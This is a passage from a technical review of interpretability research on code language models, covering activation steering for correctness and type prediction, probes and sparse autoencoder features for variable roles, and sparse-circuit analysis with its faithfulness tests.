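The broken programs suggest that the direction has a different function, which may be to help the model move from a comment to code. Many of the outputs were comments or empty strings, not programs with a wrong calculation. The prompt ends with the comment `# Solution:`, and the direction mostly makes spaces, tabs and comment marks more likely. If so, a model without the direction would fail every test, but the failures would be weak evidence about how it judges correctness.

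The damage was not total, because the comments were still relevant to the task. But one control is not enough to show how specific the damage was. The control feature comes from layer 1, and removing a direction the model rarely uses will do less harm than removing one it uses all the time. A fairer control would remove many directions from layer 16 that are equally active on these prompts. Another test would end the prompt with the first line of the function. If the model could then write correct programs without the direction, it had needed the direction only to start writing code.

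*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which studies true-or-false answers, screens out this kind of damage by interpreting an intervention only if the model still gives a valid answer. The equivalent for code would be to count only outputs that parse. Screening matters because steered models can be less accurate when their answers are less coherent. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), two Llama models under feature steering were right on 30 to 35% of the least coherent answers and 70 to 90% of the most coherent ones.

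### Whether one direction controls correctness

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) reports much larger gains. The experiments tested two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests. Adding a correctness direction raised the pass rate by up to 15.6% in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger one. Subtracting it lowered the pass rate by up to 12.9% and 11.7%. The paper concludes that correctness lies along a single axis that controls the output in both directions.

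The gains are better evidence for this than the losses, because many kinds of disturbance can break a program. But "up to" refers to the best result, and trying several settings will produce some good results by chance. The paper's abstract compares adding with subtracting as a control, but doesn't mention random directions. Testing random directions in as many settings would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the best setting.

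Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, did use random directions and found no gain. They studied diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They computed a direction from passing and failing attempts and added it to the hidden states of DiffuCoder-7B, also on MBPP+:

| Intervention | Pass rate |
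|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions (average of ten) | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

Random directions of the same length hardly changed the result, so the large loss in the last row is specific to that direction, though it may still reflect damage to the syntax. In a second experiment with 30 tasks, the push towards failing reduced passing programs from 15 to 5 and compiling programs from 26 to 16. The push towards passing left 14 programs passing.

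The direction contained information about correctness. It ranked passing attempts above failing ones for the same task with an AUROC of 0.842, so task difficulty can't explain the result. It also had an AUROC of 0.670 for programs that differed by a small edit, such as `<` changed to `<=`. But the first test covered only 19 tasks, and the model's uncertainty about its tokens did almost as well on it (0.838). For Qwen2.5-Coder, the model's confidence did slightly better than the probe (0.703 against 0.677).

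Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse to repair code, because one program may need a different boundary and another a missing update, and a single direction doesn't specify either correction. This explanation is sensible, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with the ICML paper because the models work differently. More targeted interventions may do better. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports gains from steering attention heads, and *CodeCircuit* reports gains from changing circuits.

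### Steering type predictions

Steering works best when the wrong answer is only one or a few tokens long. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) had five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript. They started with programs for which a model gave the right type, then renamed variables, renamed types, or deleted other annotations until the model gave a wrong one. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed a model's answer from `dict` to `Repository`, a type that doesn't exist.

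The steering vector is the average difference between the model's hidden states for the original and edited programs, measured just before the missing type. Adding it to five neighbouring layers corrected 50 to 60% of the wrong TypeScript predictions when the programs contained all kinds of edits, and up to 80% when only type names had changed.

Lucchetti and Guha used more controls than the other steering studies. Random vectors did much worse than the steering vectors, so the gain did not come from merely disturbing the model. The steering vectors worked about as well on new programs as on those used to compute them, and vectors computed from TypeScript worked almost as well on Python as vectors computed from Python. Steering nearly always did better than adding two solved examples to the prompt. No type appeared more than four times in a test set of 100, so a vector that simply favoured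 a common type would have gained little.

However, the test sets contained only predictions that the model got wrong. Accuracy started at zero and could only rise, so the tests could not measure how often steering would break correct predictions. In Tahimic and Cheng's experiment, such a test set would have produced the 4.04% figure for corrected predictions but not the 14.66% figure for broken ones.

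Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which steering activates when the edited programs fail to. Their results show that the edited programs still contain enough information for a better answer. But every right prediction in their pairs came from an original program and every wrong one from an edited program, so v could represent "ordinary-looking code" rather than anything about types, and adding it might only cancel the effect of the strange names. They could separate these explanations by computing a vector from edited programs alone, comparing those the model still gets right with those it gets wrong.

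*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, another ICML paper from 2026, found that directions can steer a model successfully and still be mislabeled. In three language models that checked arithmetic, steering with a small set of directions could turn wrong answers into right ones, which suggested that the directions encoded whether a sum was true. On new examples, a probe on those directions predicted the model's answer perfectly but predicted whether the sum was true no better than chance.

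## Neurons and sparse features read as programming concepts

A correctness direction gives a whole program a single score. Other researchers have looked for parts of a network that represent narrower concepts, such as a string, a comparison, the Go language or a variable that keeps a running total. An explanation built from such parts would be easy to read if the parts are labeled correctly.

### Single neurons

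In *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*, Saletta and Ferretti (2021) tested whether single neurons could recognise properties of Java methods. They turned the methods into vectors in three ways and trained a small network on each kind to compress and rebuild the vectors. For each neuron they tried ten thresholds, predicting that a method had a property whenever the neuron's activation was above the threshold. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the best neuron for recognising methods with many branches was right 89% of the time and the best one for methods with "hash" in their name 91%.

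The best neuron and threshold were chosen on the same methods used to report its accuracy, which inflates these figures. The inflation is probably small, because the same search with random labels reached only 52 to 54%. But the random-label test can't rule out that a neuron responds to a related property instead. Methods with many branches are usually long, so a neuron that responded to length would also have scored well. The "hash" neuron worked on vectors from code2vec, a model trained to predict method names, so much of the information was probably already in the input.

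Neurons of this kind may not reappear when a network is retrained, either. Saletta and Ferretti trained 30 such networks on different samples and looked for neurons in one network that behaved like neurons in another. Apart from neurons that were almost never active, the best matches had correlations of only 0.4 to 0.6.

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, studied transformers such as CodeBERT and treated each entry of a hidden state as a neuron, which gave 9,984 neurons per model. They trained probes to sort Java tokens into classes such as identifier, keyword, string and number. Their first CodeBERT probe was 99% accurate, but it also reached 77% in a control task with random labels. After they removed tokens that always belong to the same class, such as brackets, accuracy was 86% on the real labels and 15% on the random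 ones.

They then ranked the neurons by their weight in the probe and kept only the top ones. In CodeBERT, 299 neurons gave an accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 88.6% for all 9,984. They concluded that, across models and tasks, over 95% of neurons are redundant.

This conclusion applies only to the probe, because Sharma and colleagues removed neurons from the probe's input but not from the running model. They did not test whether CodeBERT itself needs those neurons. On one of the four tasks, matching code to search queries, probes using all the neurons scored between 47% and 54%. With two possible answers, that is close to guessing, so removing neurons could hardly lower their accuracy.

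Sorting tokens into classes may also require little processing by the model. For GraphCodeBERT, a probe using the embeddings alone reached 88.5% accuracy, as high as with all the layers together, so it could recognise a number or a string before the model had used any context. One neuron in a Python model looked like a "number neuron" because the five words that activated it most were 79, 104, 78, 118 and 99. The name is reasonable, but the researchers did not switch the neuron off to see what the model could no longer do.

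### Neurons for one programming language

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, did switch neurons off. They looked for neurons that matter to only one of five languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and scored each neuron n for each language L:

score(n, L) = average over programs in L of |a(n)| · |∂loss/∂a(n)|

Here a(n) is the neuron's activation, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the program's tokens. A high score means that the neuron is active and that changing it would affect the predictions. Yin and colleagues counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and they kept the highest-scoring ones.

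They set these neurons to zero and had the model try the same programming problems in every language, three times each. The table shows the share of problems that Llama solved at least once.

| Neurons removed | Go | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| 315 Go neurons | 4.3% | 44.5% | 43.9% |
| 315 random neurons | 32.9% | 48.2% | 42.7% |
| 4,656 Python neurons | 26.8% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
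| 4,656 random neurons | 31.1% | 37.8% | 37.2% |

The Go result is strong evidence that Llama depends on these 315 neurons to write Go. The name "Python neurons" is too narrow, since removing them damaged JavaScript almost as much. In Qwen, removing the 9,400 Python neurons lowered the Python score from 76.8% to 43.9% and left JavaScript nearly unchanged. But removing the same number of random neurons also lowered the Python score, to 54.9%.

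Neurons chosen by activation alone did much worse in this test. An older method from research on human languages also picked out "Java neurons" in Llama, but removing them raised the Java score from 49.4% to 51.5%.

Most of the random neurons probably matter less to the model than neurons chosen for a high score, so they are an imperfect control. Neurons with equally high scores in several languages would be a fairer comparison. The experiment also does not identify what the Go neurons do. They might represent something general about Go, or they might only help produce a few frequent symbols, such as `func` and `:=`, without which a program would fail every test.

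Yin and colleagues also report "concept layers" in the middle of both models, where code supposedly takes a form that doesn't depend on the programming language. At each layer, they averaged each program's hidden states and compared programs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Similarity was high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama, both between a function and a copy with random variable names and between solutions to the same problem in two languages. Probes that predict the type of syntax tree node performed worst at about the same depth.

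Yin and colleagues did not compare these similarities with those between programs that do different things. Sun and colleagues found that a few entries in hidden states are huge whatever the text, so averaged hidden states can be similar for almost any two inputs. Yin and colleagues also report that vectors from these layers help to detect clones (pieces of code that do the same thing). This is better evidence than the similarities alone, because detecting clones requires separating matching programs from others.

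### Clusters of hidden states

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) finds concepts by clustering a model's hidden states, whereas training a probe requires choosing a concept in advance. The paper uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the hidden states of tokens from 30,000 programs into 350 groups of similar vectors. A language model then names each group.

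Some groups in CodeBERT contained words that look alike, such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. Others contained words with the same grammatical function, such as `public` and `private`, or the same purpose, such as `abs`, `max` and `floor`. In 328 of the 350 groups, at least 90% of the tokens shared a label from the syntax tree.

The number 328 is hard to interpret without a random grouping for comparison. Sharma and colleagues left out the most frequent tokens, such as `int` and semicolons, so a large share of the remaining tokens may have been names. If so, many random groups would also consist mainly of tokens with the same label.

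They used the clusters to improve attribution. Suppose a version of CodeBERT trained to recognise programming languages identifies a file as PHP, and integrated gradients highlights the token `<`. That token could be a comparison, the start of a type in angle brackets or part of the tag `<?` that opens PHP code. If its hidden state falls in a cluster of opening tags, it is probably part of `<?`.

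Three researchers judged such explanations in a user study. They found the highlighted token alone was enough in 24.3% of cases, and the cluster helped in a further 37.0%. Agreement among the researchers was moderate.

The study measured plausibility. Participants judged whether the token indicates the language of the code and whether the cluster helps with the prediction, and they could answer both questions without knowing what CodeBERT computed. They also saw a language model's explanation of the cluster, which included an assessment of whether the cluster helped. Sharma and colleagues did not show some participants a random cluster with an equally fluent explanation, which would have revealed how much of the 37.0% was due to the text. They also did not remove a cluster's information from the model to see whether its prediction changed.

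### The roles of variables

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, used concepts that are harder to recognise from a single token. These come from Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied the psychology of programming and described eleven roles that variables play. The following function contains five of them:

```python
def summary(xs):
    total, count, best = 0, 0, xs[0]
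    for x in xs:
        total += x
        count += 1
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return total / count, best
```

| Variable | Role | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| `xs` | Fixed value | Keeps its first value |
| `x` | Walker | Moves through a data structure |
| `total` | Gatherer | Accumulates the effect of other values |
| `count` | Stepper | Takes values that are predictable from the start |
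| `best` | Most-wanted holder | Holds the best value so far |

The other six include the one-way flag, a true-or-false variable that changes at most once, and the most-recent holder, which keeps the latest value. Both `total` and `count` grow by addition, so a model can't distinguish their roles from the `+=` alone. It also needs information about where the added value comes from.

Vasson and colleagues wrote a rule for each role, and coding agents turned the rules into software that analyses a program without running it. To label a variable a most-wanted holder, for example, the software must find either a comparison that decides whether a new value replaces the current one or a call to `min` or `max`, and it must account for every other assignment to the variable. The researchers applied the rules to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, and the software assigned at least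 one role to about half of the 3.5 million variables. Three quarters of the labels were "fixed value", and only 1,499 variables were most-wanted holders.

A human annotator checked 660 variables without seeing the software's labels. Of the roles the software assigned, 85.5% were right, but it missed about a third of the roles the annotator found. It did very well on most-wanted holders and badly on most-recent holders, finding fewer than half of them. The sample deliberately included variables with suggestive names, such as `best`, so these rates do not describe the whole collection. Because the software missed some roles, some variables without a label still have the role, which adds noise to every later comparison.

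### Probes and sparse features on matched pairs

Vasson and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on 4,238 pairs of variables. In each pair, one variable was labeled with a given role and the other lacked that label. Both came from the same language and the same kind of declaration, and they were matched as closely as possible on properties such as name length and the number of surrounding loops. A probe that had only learned that gatherers occur in loops would therefore gain little.

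The models process code from left to right, so at `best` in `best = x` they have not yet processed the assigned value, `x`. The researchers therefore inserted a line such as `print(best)` after the statement and read the hidden state there.

The first test compared four predictors: a linear probe on the hidden state, the same kind of probe on the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of that state, a predictor using 64 SAE features, and one using a single feature chosen on separate validation data. The ranges in the table cover the five models. The last column comes from a second test, in which an edit removes the role.

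| Predictor | AUROC on matched pairs | Original ranked above edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
| Probe on SAE reconstructions | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
| One SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |

The hidden states clearly contain information about roles. Little of it comes from variable names, since the probe's AUROC fell by at most 1.7 percentage points when Vasson and colleagues gave the variables neutral names. Results varied by language, and the AUROC for steppers was 0.97 in Python but only 0.68 in JavaScript.

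A classifier that used only short sequences of characters from the code, without a language model, had an AUROC of 0.740 on a subset of the pairs, about the same as a single feature. So an SAE feature with a convincing name may contain no more information about a variable's role than the text of the code does.

### Edits that change the role

The second test used 1,698 programs in which an edit removed the role. For example, replacing `total += x` with `total = x` turns `total` from a gatherer into a most-recent holder. Language models checked that each edit removed the role, and no human reviewed their decisions.

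The character-based classifier scored the original higher than the edited version in 75% of cases, about as often as the probe on reconstructions. In all five models, probes on the reconstructions did significantly worse than probes on the hidden states, by 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points. A probe on the reconstruction can use every feature at once, so the missing information must have been either in the part of the hidden state that the SAE failed to reconstruct or in a form that a linear probe could no longer use.

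With the threshold that worked best on validation data, even the best probe still assigned the old role to 68 to 71% of the variables whose role the edit had removed. Other reported figures imply that it assigned the role to over 90% of the original variables, so the edit lowered the score but seldom took it below the threshold. This resembles the results for vulnerable code, where probes ordered pairs much better than they classified single programs. The edited `total` still starts at zero and changes inside a loop, and the probe probably relies on such context as well as on the update itself.

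The single features show the same problem more clearly. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature that best predicted most-wanted holders is described in a public catalogue as "highest or lowest extremes". It is active on `min = x` in a loop, but also on a sentence about finding the lowest fares. Its AUROC was 0.848 on matched pairs and 0.474 on the edits, the latter slightly worse than guessing.

The feature for one-way flags, described as "boolean data types", had an AUROC of 0.949 on matched pairs but only 0.354 on the edited code. A score below 0.5 means the feature was usually more active after the edit, when the variable no longer had the role. This may be because letting a flag change back adds another `True` or `False` to the code. If the researchers had tested only matched pairs, the AUROC of 0.949 would have been good evidence for a "one-way flag feature".

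The probe's accuracy also depends on where the measurement is taken. In one layer of each model, the probe ordered 79 to 92% of the edited pairs correctly at the end of the statement, but only 50 to 59% at the variable's own name, which usually comes before the change.

### Changing a role by steering

Vasson and colleagues then tested whether the features can change the programs a model writes, using MBPP tasks and three Gemma models. For each feature they tested, they also steered with ten random SAE features from the same layer as a control, whereas Tahimic and Cheng had used a single control feature.

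Adding a feature's direction rarely produced the role. In Gemma 2 2B, for the features shown in detail, it did so in 10 to 19% of the programs where the reference solution had the role and the model's own solution did not. It also had partial effects. For example, among programs that could still be parsed, adding the stepper feature raised the share with a call to `range` by 20 percentage points.

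Removing a direction had a larger effect. The role disappeared in 244 of 387 cases across the three models, but only 21 of those programs passed their tests. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the most-wanted-holder feature eliminated the role every time, and so did removing one of the random features.

A low number of passing programs does not by itself count against the features. To work without its gatherer, a program needs a different solution, such as `sum(xs)` in place of a loop, and small models may not find one. Comparing the chosen features with random ones is a fairer test. Role changes in programs that passed were 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points more common with the chosen features, but none of the six differences was statistically significant. The samples were small, so a modest effect remains possible.

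Individual successes can be misleading, because any push that gets the model to write a real program can repair an empty one. Gemma 3 4B had written only `return 0` for a task that asked for the most frequent item in a list. With the most-wanted-holder feature added, it wrote a working search that kept the best count so far. But the intended role never appeared in two other repaired programs, one that computed the volume of a cuboid and the other that divided a product by a length.

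Vasson and colleagues also tried to find a steering strength that changed roles without breaking programs. They tested directions from probes and SAEs together, for up to four roles in three models, and allowed no net loss of correct programs on the calibration tasks. In ten of the eleven combinations of role and model, the best strength was zero.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The weak results for single features could mean that the models don't store roles in this form, or that the SAEs missed the features the models do use. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs recover known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial hidden states by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of features and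 the correct average number active at once.

SAE researchers commonly measure success by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x is a hidden state, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average hidden state. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always answering with the average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reached about 0.71. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common.

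This is possible because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap heavily. Many different sums of 20 directions come close to the same point, so an SAE can rebuild a hidden state fairly well from the wrong directions.

The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for every input, did much better. It recovered 43% of the true features in this test and 99.9% when all features were equally common, so not all SAEs fail this way. The test was also harsh, because the rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 examples.

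Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on Gemma 2 2B. They fixed either the feature directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active at random values, and trained the rest. In a third version, the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. The table gives results for one type of SAE with an average of 160 active features. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

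| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, one language model described each feature from texts that activated it, and a second used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the version with limited movement. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these benchmarks are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

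That conclusion holds, but the paper's summary makes the random versions look stronger than they are. It compares the trained SAE with whichever version did best on each measure, and no single version matched the SAE on all of them. The version that came closest was not really random, because its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. That limit still lets a direction reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature it needs to represent, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. However, tighter limits reduced performance only a little further, and the causal editing score was still 0.68 with a minimum of 0.95.

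The causal editing scores also need a different baseline. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In a test on Llama-3-8B, one of the random versions explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The 0.55 for random directions in Gemma is therefore close to the score for no effect, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is well above it.

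Training also helped in most comparisons. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the partly random versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With random activation weights, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

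Their baselines would also be useful for the variable roles. Vasson and colleagues picked one feature per role from dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries, and even some random features will correlate with a role in a dictionary that large. If trained features distinguished the original programs from the edited versions better than random ones did, that would be good evidence that the SAE had learned something about what variables do.

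## Circuits in models of Python code

Finding a feature that tracks a variable's role does not explain how the network computes the role or what later layers do with it. Researchers who propose a circuit make a larger claim. They name the components that carry out a behaviour, trace what each component passes to the next, and assert that these components can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network.

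Tracing circuits is hard in ordinary transformers, which are called dense because nearly all their weights are non-zero. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2026), one reason is superposition, which can create a strong connection between two features that never interact on real text, so that the connection suggests a function that does not exist.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python while holding most of the weights at zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections.

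### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python written by larger language models. Training keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and lowers the number of non-zero weights over the first half of training. At several points in each layer, it also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations.

These models are easier to understand than dense ones, but the researchers still had to find the circuits after training. They wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. In one, the model chooses between `]` and `]]` to close a list. In another, it has to follow a variable with `.add` if the variable is a set and `+=` if the variable is a string.

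To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, one entry of a query, key or value vector, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A node that is off keeps its average value from the training text whatever the input, which is called mean ablation. With the weights fixed, pruning then sets the switches to minimise

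loss = error on the task + λ · (number of nodes that are on)

where λ determines how much the procedure favours small circuits. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and every token. Afterwards the researchers look for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target error. They also rescale the pruned model's final scores, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified.

If the remaining nodes still do the task, they are sufficient for it. To test whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues removed only those nodes from the full model, which ruined its performance on the task.

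Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense models at the same task error. Making a model of a given size sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, and each one covers only a single task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tested individual weights on general text instead. A language model described when removing a weight changes the predictions, and the researchers checked each description on new text. The descriptions passed for 17% to 35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones.

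### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

Python accepts both `"hello"` and `'hello'`, but the closing mark must match the opening one. After `print("hello world`, the model should choose `")` and not `')`. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) traces the circuit in four steps:

1. The embeddings of single and double quotes write to different entries of the residual stream.
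2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these entries. One detects a quote of either kind, and the other distinguishes double from single.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening quote and receives its type.
4. The type raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The table follows `print("hello world` through the attention head, using invented numbers. The query is 1, so each token's score equals its key.

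| Token | Key: is it a quote? | Value: which type? | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| `("` | 5 | +1 | 0.980 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

The head writes 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 into the hidden state of `world`, which favours `")`. If the string had opened with a single quote, the value would be −1 and the head would write −0.98.

The circuit consists of five entries of the residual stream, the two neurons, one query-key pair and one value. According to OpenAI, its connections can do the task alone, and the model fails without them.

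The query appears to be the same for every input, as in the table. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at a constant value in the full model and measuring the prediction error on general training text. The error rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the attention output to zero. The simplified description is therefore a close approximation that loses about 18% of what this output contributes.

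### Predicting the model's mistakes

The circuit that chooses between `]` and `]]` has a weakness in how it measures nesting depth. One attention head averages a signal from open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and the model uses this average as the depth. A later head favours `]]` only if the average is large enough.

Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, and the model chooses `]]` only when the average is above 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model should wrongly choose `]`. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model wrongly choose `]]`.

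Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full model as well as the pruned circuit. The errors on long lists also varied with the size of the depth signal. This is better evidence than the pruning, because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it.

The comment trick also worked on dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is not limited to sparse models. The trick alone can't confirm the exact components, because any model that averages brackets would make the same mistake. The match with the depth signal is more specific evidence.

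The readable description covers only part of the pruned circuit. It includes six channels with 283 connections but leaves out other attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. The researchers also removed a layer that mostly repeated the depth signal, and they strengthened the earlier one to compensate.

The account of variable types is only partial. When a program contains `current = set()`, one attention head copies the name `current` to the token `set()`. When `current` appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it, which is a form of data flow.

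### The cost of sparsity and the link to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to train leading models this way, so the method's practical value depends partly on whether sparse circuits can explain dense models.

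Their first attempt uses bridges, which are linear maps between the hidden states of a dense model and a sparse one. They train the sparse model and the bridges so that either model's later layers can take the other's translated hidden states and still produce the dense model's output.

In one experiment, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string. They moved the sparse model's quote-type signal towards its value for single quotes, translated the change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar change from `return True` towards `while True` raised its probability of a colon, but the effect was weaker.

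These results show that an interpretable change in the sparse model can steer the dense one. They are weaker evidence that the two share a circuit, because the training rewards bridges whose translations lead to the right output. The dense model could respond to the translated signal even if it normally computes the quote type another way.

Comparing circuits directly is also difficult. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits from a dense model and one in which 75% of the weights are zero, both of which predict steps in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than random circuits would. Their sets of attention heads overlapped much more, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random instead of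 by a fixed rule.

Sheng and Fu also found evidence that their circuits had a specific function. Some components belonged to the circuit for proofs that combine several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these components from a sparse model made it worse at the combined proofs but mostly preserved its accuracy on the simple ones.

### Circuits that the original model does not use

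Pruning searches for any small set of nodes that can do the task, but the full model may not rely on that set. Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* by repeating the method on two-layer models trained on short stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori also found four signs that the circuits could be unfaithful.

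*Nonsense tasks.* After text such as "when leo ran to the beach," the model should predict "he", and after similar text about Mia it should predict "she". A circuit of about ten nodes was enough for this task. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a rule the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy.

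In the pronoun task, the pruned model left out the step by which the full model finds the name. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned model the same head attended equally to every token. The pruned model still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names, so the other tokens contributed little.

Pruning changed the roles of some nodes. In one pruned model, a node was negative for female names and close to zero for everything else. In the full model, the same node was positive for male names. Another node detected questions only after pruning. Labels based on the pruned model would therefore misdescribe what these nodes do in the full model.

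A circuit may behave differently on inputs unlike those used for pruning. After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should predict "him", which refers to Leo. Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender.

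The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the faulty method. But many of the 77 pruning runs that did well on the original sentences produced circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the new ones. The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

The last test is the most convincing because it compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's behaviour. The nonsense task shows that pruning can create a behaviour, but the circuit for that task needed three times as many nodes as the circuit for the real task, so an unusually large circuit is some evidence that pruning created the behaviour.

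Drori's models were much smaller than OpenAI's, and the tasks were in English, not Python. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, the pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes. One commenter said zeroing had generally produced larger circuits in their own experiments, but found the evidence about changed roles very clear.

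The objection is to the pruning method, not to training with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues had themselves called mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Their circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs. The bracket circuit has better support than Drori's circuits, or any circuit whose only support is that it is small and does the task, because it predicted errors in the full model.

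### Stricter ways of removing components

Pruning can wrongly remove components that cancel out. Suppose the kept nodes add 2 to the score of the right answer, node A adds 3 and node B subtracts 3. Removing A and B together leaves the score at 2, so both seem irrelevant, but removing only A lowers it to −1. The circuit leaves out both nodes even though the full model depends on the balance between them.

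Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, address this with an adversary. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts. After pruning has chosen which parts to keep, the adversary searches for the combination of other parts whose removal does the most damage, and the chosen parts must still work when that combination is removed.

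For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. With everything outside the 150-part circuit turned off, the probability rose to 1.000. With the most damaging removals, it fell to 0.443, so even this circuit did not capture all of the computation.

Circuits found without an adversary had far fewer parts and often reached almost 100% accuracy, well above the full model. Braun and colleagues regard this as a sign that the circuits are unfaithful, and think the problem affects much circuit research. Gao and colleagues' pruning also removes all nodes outside the circuit at once, without an adversary.

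The choice of removal method had already affected the measured faithfulness of an older circuit for completing docstrings, the descriptions inside Python functions. According to *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024), the circuit's score fell sharply when the researchers removed connections at the token positions it specified. It rose again when they replaced the removed values with averages instead of values from other prompts.

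### How CodeCircuit builds an attribution graph

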